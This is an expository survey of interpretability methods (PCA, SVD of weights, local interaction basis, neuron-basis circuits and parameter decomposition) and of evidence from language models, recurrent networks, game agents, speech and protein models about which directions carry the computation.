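Patching a group of components in one layer can show that they affect the output, but not how earlier layers produced them or how later layers use them. Explaining a circuit requires identifying the units that matter in each layer, describing the connections between them, and giving evidence that the behaviour depends on those connections.

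A standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification, the task in which a model should answer "Mary" because the sentence has already mentioned "John" twice. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) describes the circuit's main parts in GPT-2 small as attention heads in different layers. Duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name. Inhibition heads use this signal to lower a mover head's attention to that name, and the mover head copies the other name to the output.

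Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain how to test a single connection, say from part A to part B. The investigator runs the model on two prompts and records A's outputs, A₁ and A₂. While rerunning the model on the first prompt, the investigator changes B's input from x to

x − A₁ + A₂

All other parts still receive A₁, so any change in the output must come through the direct connection from A to B. This is possible because B's input is a sum of everything that earlier parts wrote to the residual stream.

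The same test works for principal components if the investigator replaces only the part of A's output that lies along a component. PCA supplies candidate units but doesn't show which of them are connected, and it can leave out the units that matter.

### A layer that reads only PC3

Suppose the activations in layer 1 have three PCs with variances of 90, 9 and 1, and an input has coordinates c₁, c₂ and c₃ along them. Layer 2 has two neurons:

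y₁ = 3c₃
y₂ = 4c₃

An input with coordinates (12, −4, 1) gives the neurons values of 3 and 4. To keep 99 percent of the variance in layer 1, an investigator keeps PC1 and PC2 and sets c₃ to its average, 0. Both neurons then output 0 for every input. Deleting PC1 and PC2 instead has no effect on layer 2.

PCA on layer 2 does not reveal this. The first PC points along (0.6, 0.8) and accounts for all of the layer's variance, which is 25. The investigator would end up with two components in layer 1 and one in layer 2, with no connection between them.

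The missing information is in the weights. Let W be the matrix that maps layer 1 to layer 2, and let v be a PC of layer 1 with eigenvalue λ. Moving the activation by 1 along v changes layer 2 by a distance of ‖Wv‖, which we can call the gain. The variance that this PC causes in layer 2 is

λ ‖Wv‖²

For PC3 the gain is 5, so the result is 1 × 5² = 25.

Gain can also be misleading, for example when another neuron in layer 2 has a weight of 100 on a fourth direction but the activations never vary along that direction.

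| Direction in layer 1 | Variance in layer 1 | Gain | Variance caused in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| PC2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| PC3 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Fourth direction | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Finding PC3 requires both PCA of the activations and a decomposition of the weights. PCA alone ranks directions by their variance in layer 1, so PC1 comes first, while the decomposition alone ranks them by gain, which puts the useless fourth direction first.

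Choosing each layer's basis separately can also make simple connections look complicated. Suppose layer 1 carries two independent signals, a and b, each with variance 1, and layer 2 doubles a and copies b. The variances in layer 2 are 4 and 1, so PCA recovers both signals there. In layer 1 the variances are equal, so PCA may return (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead. The circuit has two connections, with strengths 2 and 1, but a diagram drawn using these components would show four, with strengths 1.41, 1.41, 0.71 and −0.71.

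Nonlinear layers cause a further problem, because the effect of one PC can depend on another. Let a be 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 for negated sentences and 0 otherwise, and suppose each has its own PC. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only for negated past-tense sentences. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's value by 1 if the sentence is negated and by 0 if it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, the average strength of the connection is 0.5, which doesn't match the actual effect for any input.

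### Queries and keys in Chinchilla

PCA avoids some of these problems when it describes a connection that researchers have already located. Lieberum and his co-authors used it this way in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They studied how the model converts the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the corresponding letter. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 32 percent when judged on the text of the answers but 26 percent, about chance, when it had to give the letter. The large model scored 65 percent on the text and 68 percent on the letter.

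The researchers first looked for the parts that directly raise the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 parts from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the attention heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Their queries depend on earlier heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.

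To find out what the correct letter heads look for, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries from the final token and keys from the four letters in 1,024 prompts. They split each query and key into its average and a deviation, q = q̄ + q′ and k = k̄ + k′, so that the attention score becomes

q·k = q̄·k̄ + q′·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k′

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't help the head choose a letter. The third could help, but only q′·k′ contained much information about the right answer. The researchers therefore ran PCA on the deviations of the queries and keys together.

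Three components captured roughly 65 to 80 percent of the variance. Patching attention patterns computed from these three had the same effect as patching the full patterns, so the remaining 20 to 35 percent made no measurable difference on these questions. Pooling queries and keys also gave them a shared basis, which avoids the mismatch that arises from fitting them separately.

The keys fell into four clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four equally distinct labels always need three components, so the number of components doesn't show how many other distinctions the head can make.

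The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as "second option". They tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the components they had already fitted:

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the three components recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
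- With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Only the random letters tested the compression well, because with numbers little of the behaviour remained even before compression. Similarly, in the nested-bracket transformers, keeping only a few components failed on new kinds of input. In Chinchilla, the queries and keys from altered prompts mostly pointed in roughly the right directions but were closer to the average. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the subspace partly represents a position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D.

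PCA thus gave a compact description of one connection on ordinary questions. The researchers ran it after they had used patching and attention patterns to identify the heads and knew which tokens to collect. Running PCA on every layer of the model would not have identified the heads or the tokens.

### Weighting activations by their effect on the next layer

The PC3 example suggests correcting PCA by choosing directions based on both how much activations vary along them and how strongly the next layer responds to them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a four-step method, the local interaction basis (LIB), that does this for a whole network.

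1. Run PCA on the activations of each layer. Discard directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
2. Start near the output and work backwards. At each layer, compute the Jacobian for every input, which is a table of gradients showing how each feature in the next layer responds to each direction in this one.
3. Stack the tables for all inputs and take a singular value decomposition. The directions it finds on the input side become the new basis.
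4. Discard directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the rest by the size of their effect.

In the PC3 example, the first step removes the fourth direction, because the activations don't vary along it, and the last step removes PC1 and PC2, leaving only PC3. Because the method uses gradients from many inputs, it can also handle nonlinear layers, although it must still use a single basis for all the inputs.

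Bushnaq and colleagues then built a graph with the LIB directions as nodes and the strengths of their effects on one another as edges. They removed edges, starting with the weakest, until performance dropped, to see how many a network needs. They did the same with ordinary PCs and compared the two on small networks and language models.

On small networks, LIB improved on PCA in some respects. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the researchers counted about 14 PCs in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 LIB directions. In the final layer, PCA had many irrelevant directions and LIB had none. LIB also needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. LIB's directions were not clearly easier to interpret, since PCA found at least as many directions dominated by a single frequency in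 four of the five networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. LIB always needed fewer edges than PCA for these networks. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, whereas PCA spread it over several. In the final layer, LIB's direction distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946.

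The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54 percent of the variance along this direction. The rest might have been noise or a second function. To find out, the researchers set each picture's coordinate to the average for its true group, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This shows that the later computation uses the direction for this distinction, and that at least some of the other variation was harmful noise. It doesn't show that the network was better than it seemed, because the intervention gave it part of the answer.

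The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the passage explained about 97 percent of the variance in the first four directions of the local interaction basis (LIB). PCA gave very similar results. Most of the later directions in either basis were hard to interpret. For example, one LIB direction had its highest values on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, and its lowest on "cos", but neither pattern explained the values in between.

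With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges while raising the model's loss by no more than 0.1, an increase they describe as relatively large. LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy. The graph was still too dense to interpret, apart from some connections related to position. On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, LIB consistently gave a sparser graph than PCA in the attention and MLP layers. The researchers had used more data relative to that model's size, so the Jacobians for GPT-2 may have been too noisy. They doubt that more data would have made the GPT-2 graph readable.

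These results suggest that reading from low-variance directions isn't the main reason PCA fails to reveal circuits in language models. LIB corrects for this problem. It also relaxes the requirement that directions be perpendicular, by rescaling the activations before rotating them. But, like PCA, it can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is why it failed on language models.

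### Singular vectors of the weights

Other researchers decompose the weights and leave the activations aside. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a layer's weight matrix into a sum of terms. Each term multiplies the input's coordinate along a direction v by a singular value σ and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are mutually perpendicular, and so are the u's. Because this SVD uses weights rather than activations, it can be computed without running the model on any text. It describes what the matrix would do with any input, including inputs that never occur.

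Principal component analysis suits attention heads because two matrices summarise most of what a head does. The QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each matrix is 768 by 768 but has only 64 nonzero singular values, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

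Merullo and colleagues used this to look for connections between heads. An existing measure scores how strongly one matrix writes to the directions that another reads:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When they applied it to whole heads, the scores were so noisy that pairs known to interact did not stand out from random pairs. They then split each earlier head into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately. In one inhibition head, a single term connected to the mover head far more strongly than the others did, at 5 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern, and the duplicate-token head used two terms.

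Deleting the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. The researchers also replaced a head's output with a multiple of its term. Depending on the direction of the change, this suppressed whichever name came first in the sentence or whichever came second, so the term carries a name's position rather than its identity. To guard against the patching illusion, they also patched these directions between similar sentences. This removed 97.5 percent of the gap between the two names' scores and switched the answer in 35 percent of cases, close to the 45 percent that Makelov and colleagues achieved by optimising a direction for the purpose.

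The same channels matter when GPT-2 has to recall an item from a list. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues took three terms from the inhibition heads and tried many positions in the three-dimensional space they span. Different regions of the space made the mover head attend to different places in the list. When they set the activations to the region for the right item, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51 percent, as good as the unmodified model with four. Because they used the right answer's position to choose the region, the result shows that the space controls which item the model selects, but not that the model could have found the answer unaided. Beyond nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented, which may explain why the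 model struggles with long lists.

The method has limits. The researchers found no low-dimensional channel for a third kind of connection, in which an earlier head affects a later head's keys. They also began with a circuit that others had already mapped. They could not compute scores for connections through queries or keys in models such as Llama, because of how these models encode position.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the approach to MLP blocks and let an algorithm choose the terms. They gave every singular term in GPT-2 small a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

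KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ · (sum of the masks)

The KL divergence measures how much the masked model's probabilities differ from the original model's and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how strongly training favours using few terms. The experiments covered indirect object identification, number comparison, and choosing the right pronoun for a name.

| Task | Terms kept | KL divergence | Exact match |
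|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7 percent | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Number comparison | 4.8 percent | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2 percent | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The terms that Ahmad and colleagues selected preserved the model's predictions much better than random terms or those with the largest singular values. The researchers conclude that few terms are needed in all three tasks, but the exact-match score for number comparison was 0.33, which is a substantial loss.

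Ahmad and his co-authors also examined one head in detail. Its largest singular term responded mainly to the first token of the text, its 7th separated names from actions, and its 28th marked people and other entities. The largest term was again about position, as PC1 often is, and terms more relevant to the task came later. They decompose every matrix separately and warn that this may hide behaviour that arises from interactions between parts, a weakness shared by PCA fitted layer by layer.

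### Why singular vectors might match features

The definition of the SVD does not guarantee that singular vectors correspond to features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when they do. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained the two together. In the simplest version, the network had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend from a query token to a key token when the query token contained one feature and the key token contained another.

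After training, the head had one large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along the query feature and its right one along the key feature. These two features had become perpendicular to all the others, even though the remaining 18 shared eight dimensions. In a larger version, each of 20 pairs of features had its own singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also prove that for a single pair the left singular vector is proportional to

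Σ⁻¹x

where x is the query feature and Σ is the sum of ddᵀ over the directions d of all the features that occur in query tokens. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. If they don't, the singular vector tilts. When the researchers made the toy features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

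The result also suggests that training may make some features perpendicular when an attention head has to distinguish them, which would help PCA separate them. But the features also need clearly different variances, and nothing about the head ensures that.

In real models the true features are unknown, so Franco and his co-authors tested a prediction instead. The attention score between tokens r and s splits into one contribution per singular term:

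score = (r·u₁)σ₁(v₁·s) + (r·u₂)σ₂(v₂·s) + …

If singular vectors match features, a few of these contributions should account for most of the head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, one to four contributions were typically enough in the heads used for indirect object identification. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration, so the singular values alone don't explain it.

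The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because each contribution also depends on the tokens' coordinates, which can be large where σ is small. In such cases, keeping only the largest singular values would discard what the head uses, much as keeping only the top PCs discarded PC3.

This evidence is indirect. Matching features would produce a preference that splits into a few terms, but finding such a split doesn't identify the features or show that each term has a single meaning.

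### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are the simplest alternative to all these directions. Many researchers have dismissed them as units for circuits because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons.

Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. The researchers estimate how much each neuron contributes to m, keep the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their averages. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

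(m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The reverse test averages only the neurons in the circuit, which should bring the same ratio close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

Earlier work had often taken the "neurons" of an MLP block to be the coordinates of its output, which are coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and his co-authors instead used the values inside the block, after its nonlinear function, where the basis is privileged. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating the contributions closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and around 200 brought both measures close to perfect.

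The researchers also traced how the model gets from a city to the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons corresponded to individual steps, such as identifying the state, and steering these groups changed the answer. At least some neuron circuits can therefore be interpreted as well as measured.

This undermines the general claim that neurons are a poor basis for explaining a network, at least for neurons inside MLP blocks. But agreement is a narrow task, and the sentences in each pair differ only in grammatical number. A neuron that encodes number in these sentences may do something else in other texts, so a small circuit doesn't imply that each of its neurons has only one meaning.

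The agreement experiments compare neurons only with SAE directions, so they can't show whether neurons or PCs are better. Adding PCs to the comparison would be easy, but simply counting units would favour them. A single PC can combine thousands of neurons, so replacing 200 neurons with 10 PCs might not make the explanation simpler.

This result is compatible with the AlexNet result. Dey and colleagues showed that a few PCs explain most of the variance in a layer, and Arora and colleagues showed that a few neurons account for one behaviour. Both could be true of the same layer if most of its variance is irrelevant to that behaviour.

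### Decomposing the parameters

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, object to using activations as the starting point for interpretation. Describing activations doesn't explain how the weights produced them. They say this makes it hard to edit a network predictably or to foresee how it will behave on new kinds of input. They instead divide the weights into parts and look for the parts the network needs for each input.

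Like the SVD, the method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of terms, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. But the directions of different terms don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. This lets the method represent computations on features in superposition.

Many decompositions would reproduce the same weights, so training favours those that need as few terms as possible for each input. A second network estimates how important each term is for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Removing unimportant terms, fully or partly and in any combination, should then preserve the original model's predictions.

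Removing all the unimportant terms together would be too weak a test. If one term adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant, although removing either alone shifts the score by 5. Trying every combination would take far too long, so an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, and training makes the decomposition robust to those removals.

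This approach would handle the PC3 example correctly. The weights that read PC3 would count as important because removing them changes the output. The weights that read the fourth direction would not, however large they are, because no input activates them. The decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights, so weights that seem unimportant on one set of texts could turn out to be important on another.

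Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that its terms are about as interpretable as those of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate the computation of an MLP block. They also report that the method achieves a better balance between using few terms and reproducing the model's output. With it, they found computations spread across several attention heads, which decomposing each head separately would split up. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

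These are the developers' own results on a small model, and the comparison is with transcoders rather than PCA. Chinchilla has about a thousand times as many parameters, and PCA could still describe the queries and keys of its correct letter heads. When other methods have already located a connection, PCA remains a first step that takes much less compute.

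## Recurrent networks, game-playing agents, and models of speech and proteins

Outside image classifiers, PCA has its longest record in recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every step with the same function:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current input and hₜ is the new hidden state. A recurrent network applies the same function F at every time step, whereas a transformer has different weights in every layer. If a PCA plot of the hidden states suggests a mechanism, an investigator can check whether F would produce it.

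### Where a network comes to rest

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a way to make this check. They studied networks whose state x changes continuously in time, with velocity F(x).

1. Run the trained network and record the states it passes through.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust x to minimise q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖². This is zero only at a fixed point, where the network stops moving. Slow points, where q is small but not zero, are also useful, because the network may hardly move there in the time a task takes.
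3. Approximate F near each of these points by a linear function. Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe how small displacements shrink, grow or rotate.
4. Plot the points and the recorded states on the leading PCs.

Fixed-point analysis of a recurrent network uses PCA only at the last step, to plot the results. It finds the fixed points from the network's full equations, so they can contradict what the plot seems to show.

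In one test, a network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the matching bit, and the network had to hold it until the next pulse on that input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight, one for each combination of the three bits, were attractors, states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the network in every direction except one.

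In the plot, the network appeared to switch between memories by passing near a saddle. Sussillo and Barak tested this on one switch by varying the size of the pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer to the saddle, until the network switched to the new memory.

The first three PCs displayed the network's memories well but left out the pulses that start every change of memory, because the pulses lay along other directions. To see the pulses, the researchers had to plot PC3 against the direction of the input.

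A second network, with 200 units, produced waves at any of 51 frequencies. In the principal components, the network's activity during each wave traced a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The linear approximation at that point closely predicted the wave's frequency, although the activity stayed far from the point.

### The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied principal component analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four recurrent architectures on three sets of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM has gates that control what the network keeps.

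In a PCA of all the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews, the top two or three PCs explained about 90 percent of the variance. An untrained LSTM spread its variance over many more dimensions on the same reviews, so the concentration came from training.

On the plot, the state started near the centre. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. This looked like a line attractor, a line of fixed points where the state can rest at any point. If so, the state's position on the line would be a running total of the evidence so far.

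Several checks against the network's equations supported this interpretation. When the researchers cut off the input, the state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. They found about 500 fixed points, which lay along a one-dimensional curve. A separate method that works in the full space, without PCA, put the points in a matching order.

They also measured how long the network remembers a word. Along an eigenvector of the linear approximation with eigenvalue λ, each later step multiplies the word's effect by λ. The effect fades with a time constant of

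τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

tokens. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest less. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, about 84 percent of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction and about 17 percent along the next two. The slowest direction also pointed along the curve of fixed points, which in turn lined up with the weights that produce the answer.

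This is much stronger evidence than the plot. Variance plays no part in computing the eigenvectors, so they could easily have pointed somewhere else.

The account is incomplete. The researchers did not remove any PCs to see whether the classifier would fail. Their linear approximation was off by about 10 percent at each step, and these errors built up over a review until the approximated network classified much worse than the original. The line attractor keeps a running total that ignores word order, so it can't explain why the three gated architectures scored about two percentage points higher on Yelp than a classifier that only counts words. On IMDB film reviews, the word counter beat all four networks, so a running total may be most of what those networks compute.

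### Classifiers with more than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended this work to other kinds of label. They used natural text, such as news articles and reviews, and artificial text in which each word counts as evidence for a known class.

| Task | Shape of the hidden states | Dimensions | Variance they explain |
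|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics, artificial text | triangle | 2 | over 97 percent |
| N topics, artificial text, N up to 10 | simplex | N − 1 | over 95 percent |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | plane | 2 | over 98 percent |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | square | 2 | nearly all |

A simplex is the counterpart of a triangle in any number of dimensions, such as a tetrahedron for four topics. The number of dimensions matches what the network has to store. If every text has exactly one of three topics, only the relative scores matter, and two numbers are enough to record them. Two emotions that can occur together each need a separate total. Star ratings also needed two numbers, roughly for how positive and how intense a word is, so "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor".

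Aitken and colleagues checked the number of these dimensions in two ways. They counted the directions along which the network retains information for a whole document, and found two for three topics, three for four topics and two for star ratings. They also applied a singular value decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each class. This gave the same number of dimensions as the hidden states, even though the table is computed without the network.

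The slow directions are evidence against reading that second result as a sign that the hidden states merely copy patterns in the data. These directions lie in the same plane as the fixed points and let the network hold its place there. Training settings also affect the number of dimensions, which fell under a strong penalty on large weights.

In these networks, PCA finds the right plane but not the right axes within it. When three topics are equally common, the output layer uses directions 120 degrees apart, and the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. The principal components are therefore arbitrary, as they are for the pentagon in the toy model of superposition.

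### Why variance follows memory

A short calculation suggests why PCA suits recurrent networks. Suppose that each word adds an independent random amount with variance σ² along some direction, and that the network multiplies what is already there by λ at each step. After t words the variance along that direction is

σ² (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

After 175 words, the variance is about 148σ² along a direction with a time constant of 1,000 tokens and about 1.6σ² along one with a time constant of 2 tokens. The slow direction has more than 90 times the variance, even though each word affects both directions equally. PCA on the hidden states therefore ranks directions partly by how long information persists along them.

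In a classifier that has to add up evidence over a whole document, directions that retain information for a long time also tend to be important to the output. But a network could also accumulate information that doesn't affect its output. The alignment with the output weights matters in the sentiment networks because it shows that the classification depends on what they accumulate.

The calculation also predicts that PCA will give too little weight to signals that matter only briefly, as it did with the pulses in the three-bit network. Negation in text is a likely example. Aitken and colleagues describe later work in which a sentiment network handles phrases such as "not good" by entering an additional subspace after the modifier. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses a toy task in which "not" affects four time steps and "extremely" affects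 only the next word. Directions that carry such short-lived information would contribute little variance over a long review, however much they change its meaning.

### Agents in mazes and games

The most thorough recent study of agents is *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained recurrent agents to cross mazes and play several simple video games. In the 10 by 10 mazes, an agent could see only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it started again in the same maze but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned.

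After a few attempts, an agent usually settled on a route. The researchers ran PCA on the hidden states from this stage, and the plotted states traced a closed loop. They found such loops with two training methods and three architectures.

The loops alone are weak evidence. An agent that repeats a route sees the same things in the same order, so its hidden state is likely to repeat too, and a closed path stays closed when projected onto any plane. PCA can even turn smooth drift into curves, and neuroscientists use surrogate data to check for this.

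When Li and colleagues disturbed the agent's position or its hidden state, the state soon returned to the loop. They also ran pairs of almost identical agents for 1,000 steps. The difference between the two agents shrank on average in trained networks and grew in randomly initialised ones. These measurements use the full state of the agent and the environment, so they don't depend on the PCA plot.

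The researchers used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find out what the loops represent. Given two descriptions of the same cases, CCA finds a direction in each so that the coordinates along them are as strongly correlated as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of directions. The two descriptions here were the route and the centre of the loop. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs, whereas in a random network forced to take the same actions they dropped sharply after three.

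They then gave the agent a hidden state from the loop for the best route, but randomised everything except its coordinates on the top CCA directions. The agent typically settled on the route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 when it had to explore. Randomising only the top directions removed this advantage.

This is good causal evidence, but for directions that the researchers found using information about the routes. They used PCA only to draw the loops. Repeating the experiment with the same number of leading PCs would be simple and would test whether PCA finds the directions that matter without that information.

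*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses directions other than principal components. The researchers used probes to identify, from an agent's hidden state, which squares it plans to step on. They then added the probe's direction for "never" (the agent won't step on this square) to the hidden state at chosen squares, and compared the agent's plans with and without the change.

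### State-space language models

State-space models also carry a hidden state from one token to the next, but they update it linearly. In discrete steps, the basic form is

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ
yₜ = C hₜ + D xₜ

where yₜ is the output. In Mamba, the best-known of these models, B, C and the length of the time step depend on the input, as *GHOST* (2026) explains. The model can therefore write one token strongly into its state and almost ignore the next.

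There is little direct evidence about PCA here. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) reports a PCA of Mamba's time steps, which form an 88-number vector for each character, on the test portion of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The first principal component (PC1) explained 79 percent of the variance. The vectors control how the hidden state changes but are not the state itself, and the analysis involved no intervention on PC1.

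The same analysis shows that a component can hold most of the variance yet reveal little about a property the vectors encode. The researchers had also trained a related model that gives each character a single number for its importance. Regression from Mamba's vectors predicted this number with an R² of 0.38, while predicting the vectors from the number gave an R² of 0.01. If the second figure is a share of the vectors' total variance, importance can account for at most 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 percent, of the variation along PC1. Almost all of the 0.38 would then come from the remaining 87 components, which together hold 21 percent of the variance.

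A single fixed set of directions may also describe Mamba's hidden state poorly. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) measured how much each state coordinate contributes to the output in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The coordinates that contributed most changed with the text. In the most affected layers, choosing the best coordinates for each passage roughly halved the error compared with using the same coordinates for every passage.

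That result concerns subsets of coordinates rather than PCs, which can each combine many coordinates. It is still a reason to expect problems with PCA on pooled text, which averages over passages that use the state differently. Coordinates are also a more natural alternative to PCs in the models Bhattacharya studied than in a transformer's residual stream. The matrix A in these models is diagonal, so each coordinate decays at its own rate and the update never mixes coordinates directly.

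### Voices and speech sounds

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) used PCA on models that learn from audio without transcriptions to separate information about what someone says from information about who is speaking.

*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) describes a method that finds phonetic directions by averaging the activations for each of 39 phones, or speech sounds, and running PCA on the 39 averages. A similar calculation gives the speaker directions. As with the weekdays and character counts in language models, the principal components describe only the variance between labelled groups.

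The phone and speaker directions were nearly perpendicular, so it is possible to remove one kind of information and keep the other. If a speaker direction and a phone direction meet at an angle θ, deleting the speaker direction removes a fraction cos² θ of the variance along the phone direction. This fraction is a quarter at 60 degrees and less than 1 percent at 85 degrees.

Liu and colleagues deleted the speaker subspace in this way. Probes could then no longer recover the speaker effectively, and phone discrimination was better than with an earlier method. The deletion also worked for speakers not included in the fit. This is the clearest successful intervention on PCs in these four families. However, it tests what information can be extracted from the activations afterwards, not whether the speech model uses the speaker subspace to predict audio.

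The angles alone would have been less convincing, since random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. The 2024 work adds that a table of cosines ignores variance, even though overlap between two high-variance PCs matters more than overlap between two low-variance ones.

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information in self-supervised speech models* (2025) uses a measure that accounts for variance, and adds lexical tone as a third kind of information. The measure is the fraction of variance left in one set of averages after the PCs of another set are removed, so 1 means that the two are perpendicular. Removing 35 random directions out of 768 would remove only about 5 percent of evenly spread variance, so a value slightly below 1 also needs to be compared with chance.

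### Proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) averaged the final-layer activations of several such models over each protein. They pooled proteins from six groups of cellular organisms and four groups of viruses with three kinds of meaningless sequence: shuffled cellular proteins, shuffled viral proteins, and random strings of amino acids.

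PC1 closely followed the model's perplexity on amino acids hidden from it. Assigning equal probability to each of the 20 standard amino acids would give a perplexity of 20.

| Model | Variance explained by PC1 | Rank correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC-600M | 73.1 percent | 0.961 |
| ESM3-open | 67.3 percent | 0.935 |
| ESM2-650M | 54.3 percent | 0.926 |

Bigot and colleagues describe a "nativeness axis" that orders sequences by how well they fit the patterns the model has learned. Cellular proteins lie at one end, meaningless sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. Shuffling a protein keeps its length and mix of amino acids, so neither can explain why shuffled proteins lie so far from real ones.

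Novelty accounts for only a small part of the perplexity gap between cellular and viral proteins. The researchers tested this because cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by 119 to 1 in the training data, so the axis might have just separated familiar proteins from new ones. The 1,723 cellular proteins they tested, all released after ESMC-600M, had a median perplexity of 5.3, compared with 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones.

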